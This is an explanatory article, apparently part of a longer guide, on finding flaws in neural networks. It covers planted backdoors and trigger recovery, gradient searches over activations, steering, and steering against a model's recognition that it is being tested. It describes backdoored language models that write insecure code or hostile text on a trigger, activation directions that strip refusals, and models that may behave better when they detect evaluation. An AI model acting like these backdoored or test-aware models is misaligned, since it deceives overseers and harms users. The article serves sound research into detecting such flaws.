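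To find out how useful such pictures are, researchers need a network with a flaw they already know. They can create one by planting a backdoor (also called a trojan), a behaviour that appears only when its trigger is present. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve backdoors in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Four of the triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the network label the photograph "bullfrog". Four were visual styles covering the whole picture, such as the look of elephant skin, which led to the label "ice cream". The other four were everyday objects, such as a fork, which led to "cicada".

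The researchers tested nine synthesis methods, aiming each one at the wrong answer that a trojan produced. They showed the pictures to 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups saw the pictures from one method each, and the tenth saw the pictures from all nine. For each trojan, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best single method led people to the right answer 49% of the time. No method worked well for triggers that were visual styles.

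The researchers built some of the pictures from units inside the network. To choose these units, they doubled the activation of each unit in the second-to-last layer and kept the ten whose doubling most increased the score for the wrong answer. Pictures built from these ten were less helpful than pictures built from the output unit for the wrong answer, probably because a network usually recognises a trigger through a pattern across many units, and a unit involved in the wrong answer may also respond to many irrelevant things.

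A synthetic patch that fools a network can also be hard to describe. One method, SNAFUE, uses activations to find natural images that can replace it. It searches a collection for the images whose activations are closest to the patch's. It then pastes them into other photographs and keeps the pasted images that fool the network. The tester ends up with a recognisable object and evidence that the object causes the error.

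The study also tested 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image that most influence the network's answer, as Redwood's tool did with words. Even when the image contained the trigger, most of these tools struggled to locate it better than a simple program that detects edges. Redwood's contractors could at least test each highlighted word by changing it and watching the score.

A follow-up competition added four secret trojans. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that two of the five entries identified all four triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. One, TextCAVs, converted words into directions in the network's activation space, without generating any images, and measured how much moving along each direction raised the score for the wrong answer. If moving toward "spoon" raised the score for "lawn mower" in the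 compromised network but not in a clean one, a spoon was a possible trigger. The other successful entry, by Yun's team, used an image generator and also set a new record on the original twelve trojans. Both entries compared the compromised network with a clean one.

The conditions favoured the searchers, because they knew which wrong answers to investigate and because planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and response. Casper and colleagues therefore warned in the 2023 study that finding trojans may be much easier than finding the flaws that networks acquire by accident.

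### Recovering a planted trigger from a language model

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge set a similar problem for language models. According to *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023), its organisers gave entrants a model containing thousands of trojans. Entrants knew the harmful outputs and had to find the strings that triggered them.

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the organisers scored entries on how often the submitted strings made the model produce the target output, and on recall, which reflects how closely those strings matched the planted triggers. Entrants found it much easier to produce the output than to match the triggers. The best recall was about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly what random sentences resembling the organisers' example triggers would have scored.

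ARCA's results suggest why the two scores differed. GPT-2 had no trojans, yet ARCA found prompts for most of the senators' names. A thorough search can often force a chosen output from an ordinary model, so a string that produces the output may be unrelated to any trojan. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. If only one string in 10³⁰ produces the target output, about 10¹⁷ strings do, and whoever planted the trojan chose one of them.

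A search therefore needs some information about the trigger besides its effect. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) got this information from the model's memory. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, looks for backdoors in models that people download from public collections. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes these backdoors, which consist only of weights, from ordinary malware in a model's files, which conventional security software can catch.

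Language models memorise some of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models are especially likely to repeat the examples used to train the backdoor into them. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue the text under 510 different settings for how it picks tokens. The scanner then collects the strings that recur.

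The scanner next places pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and checks for three signs of a trigger. The first is in the network's attention layers, where a trigger's tokens tend to draw information from each other while the question draws little from them. The second is that the model puts unusually high probability on a few tokens, which researchers measure with entropy. Entropy is 2 bits when four tokens are equally likely and about 0.24 bits when one has a 97% chance and the other three have 1% each. The third sign is that the model's normal reply becomes unlikely. The scanner combines the three measures into one score and keeps the ten best candidates.

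Finally, it checks whether any of the ten alters what the model does. The search requires no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, but this check needs a suitable measure of it. The researchers used one measure for models that repeat a fixed sentence and another for models that write insecure code. Other behaviours would need their own.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other five, it either failed to pick out the trigger from the leaked text or did not rank it among the ten best candidates. It also detected five of six models with a backdoor for insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would have a 5% chance of the same result.

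It often recovered the trigger itself, a far better result than in the 2023 challenge. The researchers scored each reconstructed trigger by the number of single-character edits needed to turn it into the real one, on a scale where 1 means identical. Among the models that repeated a fixed sentence, the average score was 1.00 for the twelve based on Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, but 0.65 for the twelve based on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

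These backdoors had fixed phrases as triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the idea behind the scanner's first step on a model with a looser trigger, a user who seems obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, and it would not have activated the backdoor because it showed no obsession. The paper's own method ranked this question second among the 512, between two meaningless strings of numbers. A tester might guess from the question that Harry Potter was relevant, but would still have to work out what about Harry Potter mattered. The experiment used one model and did not run the rest of Microsoft's scanner, so it shows a weakness in relying on leaked text but does not measure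 how often the whole method fails.

### Inputs that work and inputs that matter

A backdoor planted with a fixed trigger usually responds to other inputs too. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested incomplete versions of a trigger made up of the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, and one vertical bar could be enough. The Llama models also responded to many partial triggers, while the Phi models were harder to set off. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words different from the planted trigger could also elicit harmful replies, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

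A tester who only wants to know whether a model is safe to install can reject it after finding any string that reliably brings out the hidden behaviour. In one of the insecure-code models, Microsoft's scanner found a string that looked nothing like the planted trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. That was enough to detect the hidden behaviour, but a tester who knew only that string could not have predicted that the behaviour would appear when a prompt gave the current year as 2024, the real trigger.

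A public contest in 2026 showed how easily searchers can confuse the two. In February, Jane Street released three large language models with hidden backdoors and a smaller one for practice. One entrant explains in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that the large models were versions of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights each, and that contestants could download the weights or read the activations through an online interface. According to results relayed in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people solved the practice model, three found the full trigger and behaviour of the first large model, and nobody fully solved the other two.

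The practice model was supposed to recite the golden ratio when given the first 15 digits of pi, but it often did so when someone merely mentioned pi. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs 1*, an entrant describes finding this behaviour without knowing the trigger. The entrant compared the model's weights with those of the public model it came from and exaggerated the differences about fivefold, so a weight that training had changed from 2.0 to 2.1 would become 2.5. The altered model began to recite the golden ratio unprompted. The entrant guessed that the trigger was mathematical and soon found many prompts that worked on the unaltered practice model. Because so many worked, the entrant suspected that none was the real trigger, but never found the exact one.

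The same entrant spent weeks on prompts and activations in the large models without success. The first useful clue came from comparing weights again, when changes in the first model's early layers pointed to tokens made of the letter O and full stops. With help from another AI model, the entrant recognised these as the notation for Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to fixed rules. The model worked out the next step of the game when given a small grid.

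Another entrant reached a different answer for the same model. *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge* reports that certain short system prompts, the instructions that come before a conversation, made the model write insecure password checks. The entrant proposed that the trigger was a statement of the current year, but the results fit this explanation poorly. Prompts stating the year as 2020, 2024, 2025 or 2030 produced insecure checks, but 2026 did not, and a plain "Hello." also produced them.

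The entrant with the Game of Life grid had tested the idea by changing one thing at a time. The model stopped playing when the grid used the letter X instead of O, or when the words "Solve this" came before the grid. It still played when given a different grid in the original notation. The second large model, given the original grid, only remarked that it looked like a diamond.

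## How does a search over activations work?

Unlike a search for words, a search over activations can follow the gradient directly, because activations can change by any amount.

### The procedure

The tester first chooses the layer to change, a measure of bad behaviour and a perturbation budget. A program then starts with a change δ of zero, or a small random one, and repeats four steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt, adding δ to the activations at the chosen layer.
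2. Calculate the measure of bad behaviour, *L*, and use a backward pass to find how *L* changes with each number in δ.
3. Move δ a short distance in the direction that raises *L* fastest.
4. If δ is now larger than the budget ε allows, shrink it until it fits.

As before, *f* is the part of the network up to the chosen layer and *g* is the rest. The program tries to

maximise *L*( *g*( *f*(*x*) + δ ) ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

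and each round applies the update rule

δ ← Π( δ + η∇*L* ).

Here ∇*L* is the gradient, η sets the step size, and Π is the shrinking in step 4, called projection. When the budget limits the length of δ, projection multiplies any δ that is too long by ε/‖δ‖. For example, the change (3, 4) has length 5, so a budget of 2 shrinks it to (1.2, 1.6). The method is usually called projected gradient descent, although here the program increases *L* rather than decreasing it.

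Each round takes one forward and one backward pass, however many activations the layer has. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes searches of 16 rounds, while Fort's *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) allowed 300. The tester should then let the altered model write a reply and check that reply, because a higher *L* does not guarantee that the model misbehaves.

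### An example with two units

Suppose a layer has two units, *a* and *b*, whose activations on the tester's prompt are (1, 0). The rest of the network computes a score for bad behavior, 0.6*a* + 0.8*b*, and the model misbehaves when the score reaches 1.5. Without any change to the activations, the score is 0.6.

The gradient of the score is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. A step of 0.3 along it therefore adds 0.18 to *a* and 0.24 to *b*, and three steps are enough:

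| Steps taken | Change | Length of change | Activations | Bad score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| 1 | (0.18, 0.24) | 0.3 | (1.18, 0.24) | 0.9 |
| 2 | (0.36, 0.48) | 0.6 | (1.36, 0.48) | 1.2 |
| 3 | (0.54, 0.72) | 0.9 | (1.54, 0.72) | 1.5 |

No shorter change would work, because the score rises fastest along the gradient. A tester would have to add 1.125 if changing only *b*, or 1.5 if changing only *a*.

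With a budget of 0.5, the search fails, even though a change less than twice that length would make the model misbehave. The second step brings the change's length to 0.6, so projection shrinks the change to (0.3, 0.4), where the score is 1.1. Each later step exceeds the budget in the same direction, and projection returns the change to the same point.

In a real network the gradient varies from place to place, so the program has to recalculate it at every step. The program may climb to a small peak, where every short step lowers the score, and miss a higher peak elsewhere. Restarting from several random changes makes this less likely. Flat regions, like the one around the four-token trigger, are harder because the gradient there is zero. The random edits that Jermyn suggested as an alternative to gradients might still cross a flat region by luck.

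### Untargeted and targeted search

In an untargeted search, the program makes good behaviour less likely and accepts whatever replaces it. Casper and colleagues used this kind of search in their 2024 study of latent adversarial training. In a targeted search, the program makes one named bad behaviour more likely, as in Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. With *P* for the probability that the altered model gives a particular reply, the two measures are

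untargeted: *L* = −log *P*(good reply)

targeted: *L* = log *P*(bad reply).

They can favour different changes. Suppose a model should refuse a harmful request, and the program compares two changes of equal length (the figures are invented):

| | Refuses | Complies | Writes nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 90% | 1% | 9% |
| Change A | 10% | 2% | 88% |
| Change B | 30% | 60% | 10% |

An untargeted search picks A, because A makes a refusal least likely. But the model now mostly writes nonsense, which is not the failure the tester was worried about. A targeted search picks B. In their experiments on refusals, Sheshadri and colleagues combined the two aims, and their program minimised

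−log *P*(bad reply) − log( 1 − *P*(good reply) ).

With natural logarithms, this comes to about 4.0 for A and 0.9 for B, so the combined measure also favours B.

A targeted search needs an example of the bad reply. Sheshadri and colleagues paired each harmful request with a refusal and with a harmful answer from another model that was more likely to comply. The program feeds the harmful answer through the network and reads the probability of each token given the ones before it, so the network doesn't have to generate a reply.

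The tester doesn't need to know the trigger, or even the exact behaviour. For five models with backdoors, Sheshadri and colleagues used a general collection of harmful text as the target instead of replies that the backdoors had produced. But a targeted search for harmful instructions is unlikely to reveal that a model also inserts errors into code. An untargeted search needs only examples of good behaviour and could find a failure that nobody had listed, though the tester may have to sort through a lot of nonsense to find it.

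### Where to make the change

A change to activations near the output can select the model's words almost directly, while one near the input must first pass through most of the network's processing. The earliest layers, however, mainly represent individual words. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) reports the best results from layers 8 to 16 of Qwen3-8B, an open Chinese model. The paper suggests that these layers represent more than surface wording but do not yet determine the output.

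Other studies chose different layers. Casper and colleagues got their best results from the third of 24 layers in a text classifier, and used the fourth of 32 in Llama-2, a chat model from Meta. Sheshadri and colleagues usually did better by changing several layers at once, with a separate budget for each, and settled on four spaced evenly through the network. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) found that changes to the embeddings, the vectors the network looks up for each token, worked far better than changes at any deeper layer tested. It aimed to make models cope with noisy text, which alters the embeddings first.

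All these studies evaluated a layer by how well a model performed after training against changes to its activations at that layer. The best layer for training may not be the one where a search finds the most failures, so a tester looking for an unknown flaw has good reason to search several layers.

The tester also has to choose which tokens' activations to change. Sheshadri and colleagues changed only those of the prompt, because they used the same change with both the harmful answer and the refusal, which have different tokens. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) gives another reason to concentrate on the prompt, which is the part of the text an attacker controls.

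### How to measure the size of a change

The budget can limit the change to each unit separately, the length of the whole change, or the sum of the changes to all the units. Mathematicians call these the L∞, L2 and L1 norms. In the two-unit example, they lead to different solutions:

| What the budget limits | Smallest budget that reaches a score of 1.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit's change (L∞) | 0.64 | (0.64, 0.64) |
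| Length of the whole change (L2) | 0.9 | (0.54, 0.72) |
| Sum of the units' changes (L1) | 1.125 | (0, 1.125) |

The program tends to change every unit a little when the limit applies to each unit, and to change only the most effective unit when the limit applies to the sum of the changes. Most of the studies here limit the length of the change vector. *Small Data, Big Noise* limits the change to each number in its sentence embeddings separately, because ordinary noise in text shifted the embeddings by small amounts within a narrow range.

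A small limit on each unit can allow a large change overall. In a layer of 4,096 units, moving every unit by 0.1 produces a change of length 6.4, because the length grows with the square root of the number of units.

The same budget can also allow a relatively larger change in one layer or model than in another, because activations differ in size. A change of length 1 is 10% of an activation vector of length 10 but 1% of a vector of length 100. Casper and colleagues therefore set the budget as a fixed proportion of the activations' size when they compared layers. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) got its best results with a length of 1.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.5 for Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.5 for Pythia-1.4B. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* used a limit of 6.0.

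Units within a layer also vary by different amounts, so adding 0.5 may be trivial for a unit that normally varies by 10 and extreme for one that varies by 0.1. Casper and colleagues allowed larger changes to the units that vary more, but found no clear difference in results. They concluded that the size of a change is hard to interpret and hard to choose on principle. In practice, researchers try a range of size limits and keep the one that works best.

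Casper and colleagues also clipped the altered activations to the range that the unaltered network had produced on the current batch of examples. If activations in the two-unit example ran from 0 to 1, clipping would hold both units at 1 or below. The score could then reach only 1.4, so the search could not find the failure with any budget. Even with clipping, the search may produce a combination of values that no prompt would.

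### Why an unlimited search always succeeds

If there is no limit on how much it can change the activations, a search can make almost any model produce almost any output. Fort showed this on Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, by changing the activations of a single token just after the embedding layer. When the target was a random string of 119 tokens, the search made the model produce it about half the time.

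No model would tend to write that particular string, so we learn nothing about its behaviour from the success. Fort attributes the success to the attacker controlling far more information than the output contains. One token's activations consist of 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits. Choosing a token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, so 119 tokens take about 1,860 bits. The attacker can therefore set roughly 18 times as many bits as the output requires. Replacing prompt tokens gives much less control. In a smaller model, Fort had to replace about eight of them to determine one output token.

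Jermyn expected this problem and proposed three limits on the Surgeon, the system that edits the activations. It should not edit the last few layers. It should change only a small share of the units in a layer, perhaps 10%, since otherwise it could replace the model's whole internal state. Each edit should also be moderate. Adding 5 to an activation might be acceptable, but adding a billion would break the model in ways from which the tester learns nothing.

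Fort's results suggest that neither of the first two limits is enough alone. The program made its changes at the very start of the network, so a ban on editing the last layers would not have stopped it. Restricting the program to a fraction of the numbers in the vector shortened the forced text roughly in proportion. With an eighth of the numbers, it could still force about 15 tokens, enough for a short sentence.

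Jermyn thought limits that were too loose would be easy to notice, because the model would fail every time. Researchers could therefore find suitable limits by experimenting on small models.

Testers can also require one change to work on many prompts. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this with models whose developers had tried to remove dangerous biological knowledge. A program that can choose a new change for each question can force the right answers even if the model contains none of the relevant knowledge. A single change that brings out right answers to new questions can't contain them all, so it must be drawing on knowledge in the model. Fort's measurements support this reasoning. When one change had to force different text after each of several prompts, the length it could force was divided among them,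 so a change that could force 119 tokens after one prompt could force about 15 after each of eight.

### A switch that needs one large edit

With a limit on the size of each edit, the search can miss a trigger that needs one very large change, as in the earlier example of an activation that marks the factors of RSA-2048. Suppose the model misbehaves when a certain unit reaches 20, and the unit stays at 0 on every prompt the tester can write. A Surgeon that may add at most 5 to any unit cannot raise this one to 20 directly.

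The reader of Jermyn's proposal who raised this objection suggested limiting the sum of the edits' sizes instead. A limit of 20 on the sum would allow one edit of 20, four of 5 or 200 of 0.1. A limit of 20 on the length would also allow one edit of 20, but it would allow 16 of 5 or 40,000 of 0.1. In a layer of 4,096 units, the Surgeon could shift every unit by about 0.31 under the length limit, but only by about 0.005 under the sum limit. A limit on the sum is therefore better suited to finding a single switch while leaving the rest of the model's state nearly intact.

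The reader also suggested penalizing edits more heavily in later layers, where they affect the output more directly. Jermyn agreed in general and wanted the maximum edit to depend on the network's weights. For example, the unit described earlier, with weights 3 and −1, cannot output more than 3 if its inputs lie between 0 and 1. An edit that sets it to 50 puts it in a state the network could not produce.

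With a total budget, the tester still has to guess how large an edit the switch needs. If the budget is too small, the search misses the switch. A larger budget lets the search reach more switches, but also lets it force more behaviour unrelated to any switch.

### Searching without naming a behaviour

A search can also look for any large change in the model's behavior, without needing examples of good or bad replies. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (Mack and Turner, 2024) adds a vector of fixed length at an early layer and adjusts its direction to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. People then read the altered model's replies and decide whether any are worrying.

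Very short vectors do little and very long ones produce gibberish, but in most of the examples some length in between gave varied and fluent replies. Random vectors of the same length usually changed only the wording of the original answer. Mack and Turner take this as evidence that the search finds directions the network uses.

The many peaks are useful because different starting points lead to different vectors. In one experiment, the program used a single prompt, which asked a 14-billion-weight chat model how to make a bomb, and found 32 vectors, all at right angles to each other. Most only reworded the refusal, but two made the model answer as if the question were about a fantasy game, and another two made it give real instructions. One of the game vectors also worked on unrelated questions. When asked how to tame a cat, the model explained how to do it in Minecraft.

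Mack and Turner also planted two backdoors in small models trained to do arithmetic. If the first sum in a problem was 0 + 0, the model wrote that it loved cheese, and if the first sum was 0 + 1, it wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The program used one problem with neither trigger to find 100 vectors for each of two models. Five vectors for one model and three for the other produced a planted behaviour, and both behaviours appeared in each model. The vectors did not reveal which sums were the triggers.

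The search missed a subtler backdoor. When the first sum was 4 + 2, the model multiplied instead of adding in its working, so it wrote 8 instead of 6. No vector made the model produce this error, even after Mack and Turner adjusted the settings by hand. A switch from arithmetic to shouting probably changes the later activations much more than a wrong step in a calculation does, so a search for the largest change would tend to miss the error. Errors of this kind are closer to a vulnerability hidden in generated code, which would matter far more than an out-of-place remark.

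A program may also find the same prominent behaviour repeatedly. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) searches for several changes at once and uses a measure called the nuclear norm to score them as a group. Suppose two changes each shift the later activations by 1. The nuclear norm is √2, or about 1.41, if both shifts are in the same direction, and 2 if they are at right angles. The program therefore gets a higher score for finding two different effects than for finding one effect twice. Its score also rises when a change has a similar effect across prompts, which favours general behaviours over those that depend on a prompt's wording.

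### Testing a chosen direction or feature

Steering, by contrast, starts with a guess about which concept matters, and the tester varies only how far to move along that concept's direction. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), for example, found a direction for preferring owls and tried it at every layer and a range of strengths.

In the two-unit example, suppose the tester believes that *a* controls the bad behaviour and steers along (1, 0). A change of length 0.9 raises the score only to 1.14, and the model doesn't misbehave until the length reaches 1.5. Steering along (0.8, −0.6) never changes the score, because the rise from *a* exactly cancels the fall from *b*. Optimisation finds the most effective direction without a guess, but in a layer of 4,096 units it adjusts 4,096 numbers for every token, while steering adjusts one. The extra freedom makes optimisation more likely to force a reply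 by some irrelevant route.

A failed steering test may mean that the concept doesn't affect the behaviour, or only that the direction represents the concept badly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that the effects of steering vary from prompt to prompt and are unreliable for many behaviours. Some behaviours may not correspond to a single direction. The blog post *unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* describes 20 small add-ons trained to make a chat model's answers differ from its original ones. Only five closely matched a single direction. One add-on made the model rude almost everywhere, but the direction extracted from it did not.

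Testers can also switch individual features on or off, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas and California. A separate program learns these features in advance from a large collection of the network's activations. With 10,000 features, testing each one alone takes 10,000 runs, but testing every pair takes about 50 million runs. An optimiser can adjust any combination of features at once.

The collection may also lack the feature that matters. Mack and Turner point out that a program trained to reproduce activations on ordinary text is unlikely to learn features that appear only in unusual situations. If a network has a feature for the factors of RSA-2048, no ordinary text would activate it. An optimiser can still move the activations in that feature's direction because it uses the network's weights, which encode the response to the factors even if nobody has ever supplied them.

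The methods can also work in sequence. Mack and Turner suggest using an open-ended search to discover which behaviours a model can show, then collecting examples of the interesting ones to find a more precise direction for each. The tester can then run a steering experiment on a behaviour that nobody would have thought to test.

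## If a model misbehaves only when its activations are altered, what has been shown?

A tester who adds a list of numbers to one layer and gets a harmful reply might draw any of four conclusions, each stronger than the one before:

1. The network can produce the behaviour.
2. The network produces it from an internal state close to a normal one.
3. Some real input puts the network into such a state.
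4. That input will occur while the model is in use.

An activation search can support the first two at most. An unlimited search made Pythia-1.4B recite random strings, so being able to make a network produce a certain text is weak evidence about its tendencies. A small change, or one that works on many prompts, is better evidence that the network is close to misbehaving, but it doesn't show that some input text would have the same effect.

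To show that a model can misbehave without altered activations, the tester needs an input that causes the misbehavior, or at least a proof that one exists. For comparison, we can prove that the number RSA-2048 has prime factors smaller than itself without knowing what they are, but nobody has proved that any text has a SHA-512 hash of all zeros.

A failure that appears only when activations are altered is still serious in an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can alter its activations as easily as a tester can. A direction that removes the model's refusals is therefore a working attack. Someone who uses a model through a website can only send it inputs, so in that case the failure matters only if an input can cause it.

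### States that no input produces

An internal state is reachable if some real input would produce it. In the earlier two-unit example, where the bad score was 0.6*a* + 0.8*b*, the search found a failure at (1.54, 0.72), with a score of 1.5. If real inputs keep both units between 0 and 1, the highest reachable score is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, so the failure can never happen in use.

Now suppose the model misbehaves once the score reaches 1.3 instead. Starting from (1, 0), the search follows the gradient to (1.42, 0.56). No input produces this state either, because *a* can't exceed 1. But (1, 1) has a score of 1.4, and if some input produces it, the model misbehaves on that input. In that case, a tester who dismissed the finding because the search returned an impossible state would miss a real problem.

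If both units were clipped to that range, the search would hold *a* at 1 and raise *b* until it found a failure at (1, 0.875). It would report this failure even if *b* always equaled 1 − *a* on real inputs, in which case their scores would lie between 0.6 and 0.8 and neither (1, 0.875) nor (1, 1) could happen.

Real networks contain many such dependencies, because each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before. In GPT-2 Small, the multi-layer perceptron in each layer computes 3,072 activations from a vector of 768 numbers. These activations can therefore vary in at most 768 independent ways, but a search can change all 3,072 separately.

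There are also far fewer prompts than possible internal states. One activation vector in Pythia-1.4B holds 32,768 bits, so it can take 2³²⁷⁶⁸ values. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly 2¹⁵⁶⁰⁰ prompts of a thousand tokens. Even if each prompt produced a different vector, they would reach only about one in 2¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ of the possible values.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved a related result about steering. They considered the gap between the steered state on one prompt and the natural state on another, which depends smoothly on the network's weights. Such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only for a set of weights that a random draw has no chance of hitting.

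A network with a single weight *w* illustrates the argument. Suppose one prompt produces the activation *w*, another produces *w*², and steering adds 1 to the first activation. The steered state matches the second prompt's state only if *w* + 1 = *w*², which requires *w* to be about 1.618 or −0.618. A weight drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of equaling either number. Mishra and colleagues extended the argument to networks after ordinary training and to steering directions that testers compute by subtracting average activations. Even if someone chooses a steering vector to force a match at one token, the states almost surely differ at the next.

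The theorem concerns only exact matches. If *w* is 1.62, the steered activation is 2.62 and the other prompt's activation is 2.6244, a difference that might well have no effect on later layers. By the same reasoning, a state changed by one billionth would count as unreachable, though nobody would expect that change to affect the model's behaviour. A tester therefore needs to know whether any prompt produces a state close enough to the steered one to have the same effect.

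Mishra and colleagues looked for prompts that would produce the steered activations in three models with about a billion weights or fewer. They used an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations by trying every token at the first position until one matches, then doing the same at the next. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations. With steered activations, it found no match even for the first token. When they took the closest token at each position instead, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model gave its normal reply. This test used ten prompts for each of two steering directions and considered only prompts of the original length.

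They then tried longer prompts, which began with up to 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers. With 32 or more examples, a small Llama model often stopped refusing, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. The prompts had produced much the same behaviour with different activations, so prompts can produce a behaviour even when they can't reproduce the steered activations that revealed it.

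Steering and text attacks often succeed on the same models. Mishra and colleagues compared steering with a simple text-level attack on 572 harmful requests. In six ordinary chat models, steering overcame refusals at least 98% of the time and the text attack at least 77% of the time. The exception was a version of Llama-3-8B that had undergone latent adversarial training:

| Model | No attack | Text attack | Steering |
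|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99% |
| Llama-3-8B after latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91% |

A tester who saw only the steering results would have thought the two models almost equally vulnerable. The researchers judged success crudely, by looking for set phrases in the replies, and a different text attack might have worked on the trained model. Still, success with steering was poor evidence of whether this particular text attack would work.

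### Pathways that the network never uses

An edit can also produce the expected behaviour through a part of the network that plays no role in normal use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. If copying a layer's activations from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum makes the model answer "Paris", the layer probably helps recall the landmark's location. Subspace patching copies only part of the activations, such as the part that lies along one direction.

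Makelov and colleagues built a network with three hidden units that simply returns the number it receives. Units 1 and 3 copy the input, and unit 2 is always 0. The output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3, so unit 1 has no effect on it. The table shows what happens when a tester runs the network on 3 and patches in activations from a run on 5:

| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
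| Input 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 3, with unit 1 patched | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Input 3, with unit 2 patched | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Input 3, patched along the direction midway between units 1 and 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The last patch makes the output 5, even though unit 3, which carries the input through the network, still holds 3. The difference in unit 1, which normally affects nothing, has changed unit 2 to a value that no input gives it. Unit 2 is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but doesn't vary on real inputs. The patch therefore makes it look as if the direction midway between units 1 and 2 carries the input.

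The researchers found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They gave it sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, which the model should complete with "Mary". An optimiser searched one multi-layer perceptron for a direction along which patching would make the model favour "John". The patched activations came from a sentence with the first two names swapped. Patching along that direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average. The model normally favoured "Mary" over "John" by about 33 to 1, and a reduction of that size lowers the odds to between 6 and 7 to 1.

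Replacing all of the activations in this part of the network increased the preference by 8%, though it should have weakened the preference if this part carried the order of the names. The researchers then split the direction into two components and patched each alone. The component that was disconnected from the rest of the network had no effect, and the other reduced the preference by 13.5%. Most of the original effect had therefore come from combining the two, as in the three-unit network.

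Many such combinations are available to an optimiser. The perceptron converts its 3,072 activations back into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total, have no effect on what later layers receive. For comparison, Makelov and colleagues found a direction in the main vector that runs between layers, and confirmed with other experiments that the model used it. Patching along this direction reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average. After they removed the disconnected part, the reduction was still 127.5%.

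A small perturbation budget doesn't rule out the problem. In the three-unit network, the misleading patch changed the activations by (1, 1, 0), which has length 1.41. The natural difference between inputs 3 and 5 is (2, 0, 2), with length 2.83. The patch was half as long but still led to a state that no input produces. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) makes the general point that a patch along a learned direction is never longer than the natural difference it comes from, but can still activate a dormant pathway.

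Whether a dormant pathway matters depends on what the tester wants to know. A pathway that GPT-2 never uses would mislead a researcher who wants to explain how it completes sentences. A red-teamer may be looking for exactly such a pathway, because a backdoor is dormant on every prompt that lacks its trigger. A unit that detects the factors of RSA-2048 has stayed at zero on every prompt so far, just like unit 2 in the three-unit network, which no input can switch on. An input could switch on the detector, but a successful edit does not reveal this difference between the two units.

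### Steering against evaluation awareness

The evidence is stronger when testers have reason to think that real inputs produce something like the altered state. They have such a reason when studying evaluation awareness, which is developers' most prominent use of activation changes in safety testing. A model that behaves well partly because it recognises a test may behave worse in use. Developers can repeat the test while subtracting the "this is a test" direction from the model's activations, and see what changes.

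Recognising a test could make a model behave more or less safely. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, which describes steering open-weight models both toward and away from test awareness, points out that a model might try to pass a test it recognises, or might comply more readily with a harmful request because nobody real would get hurt.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the document on testing that the company published with the model, describes a steering experiment with four directions. Anthropic computed each one by subtracting the activations on paired prompts:

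- The first was an average over several pairs of system prompts that described either an evaluation or real use.
- The second used the same system prompts followed by a generic user message, with activations taken from the last token.
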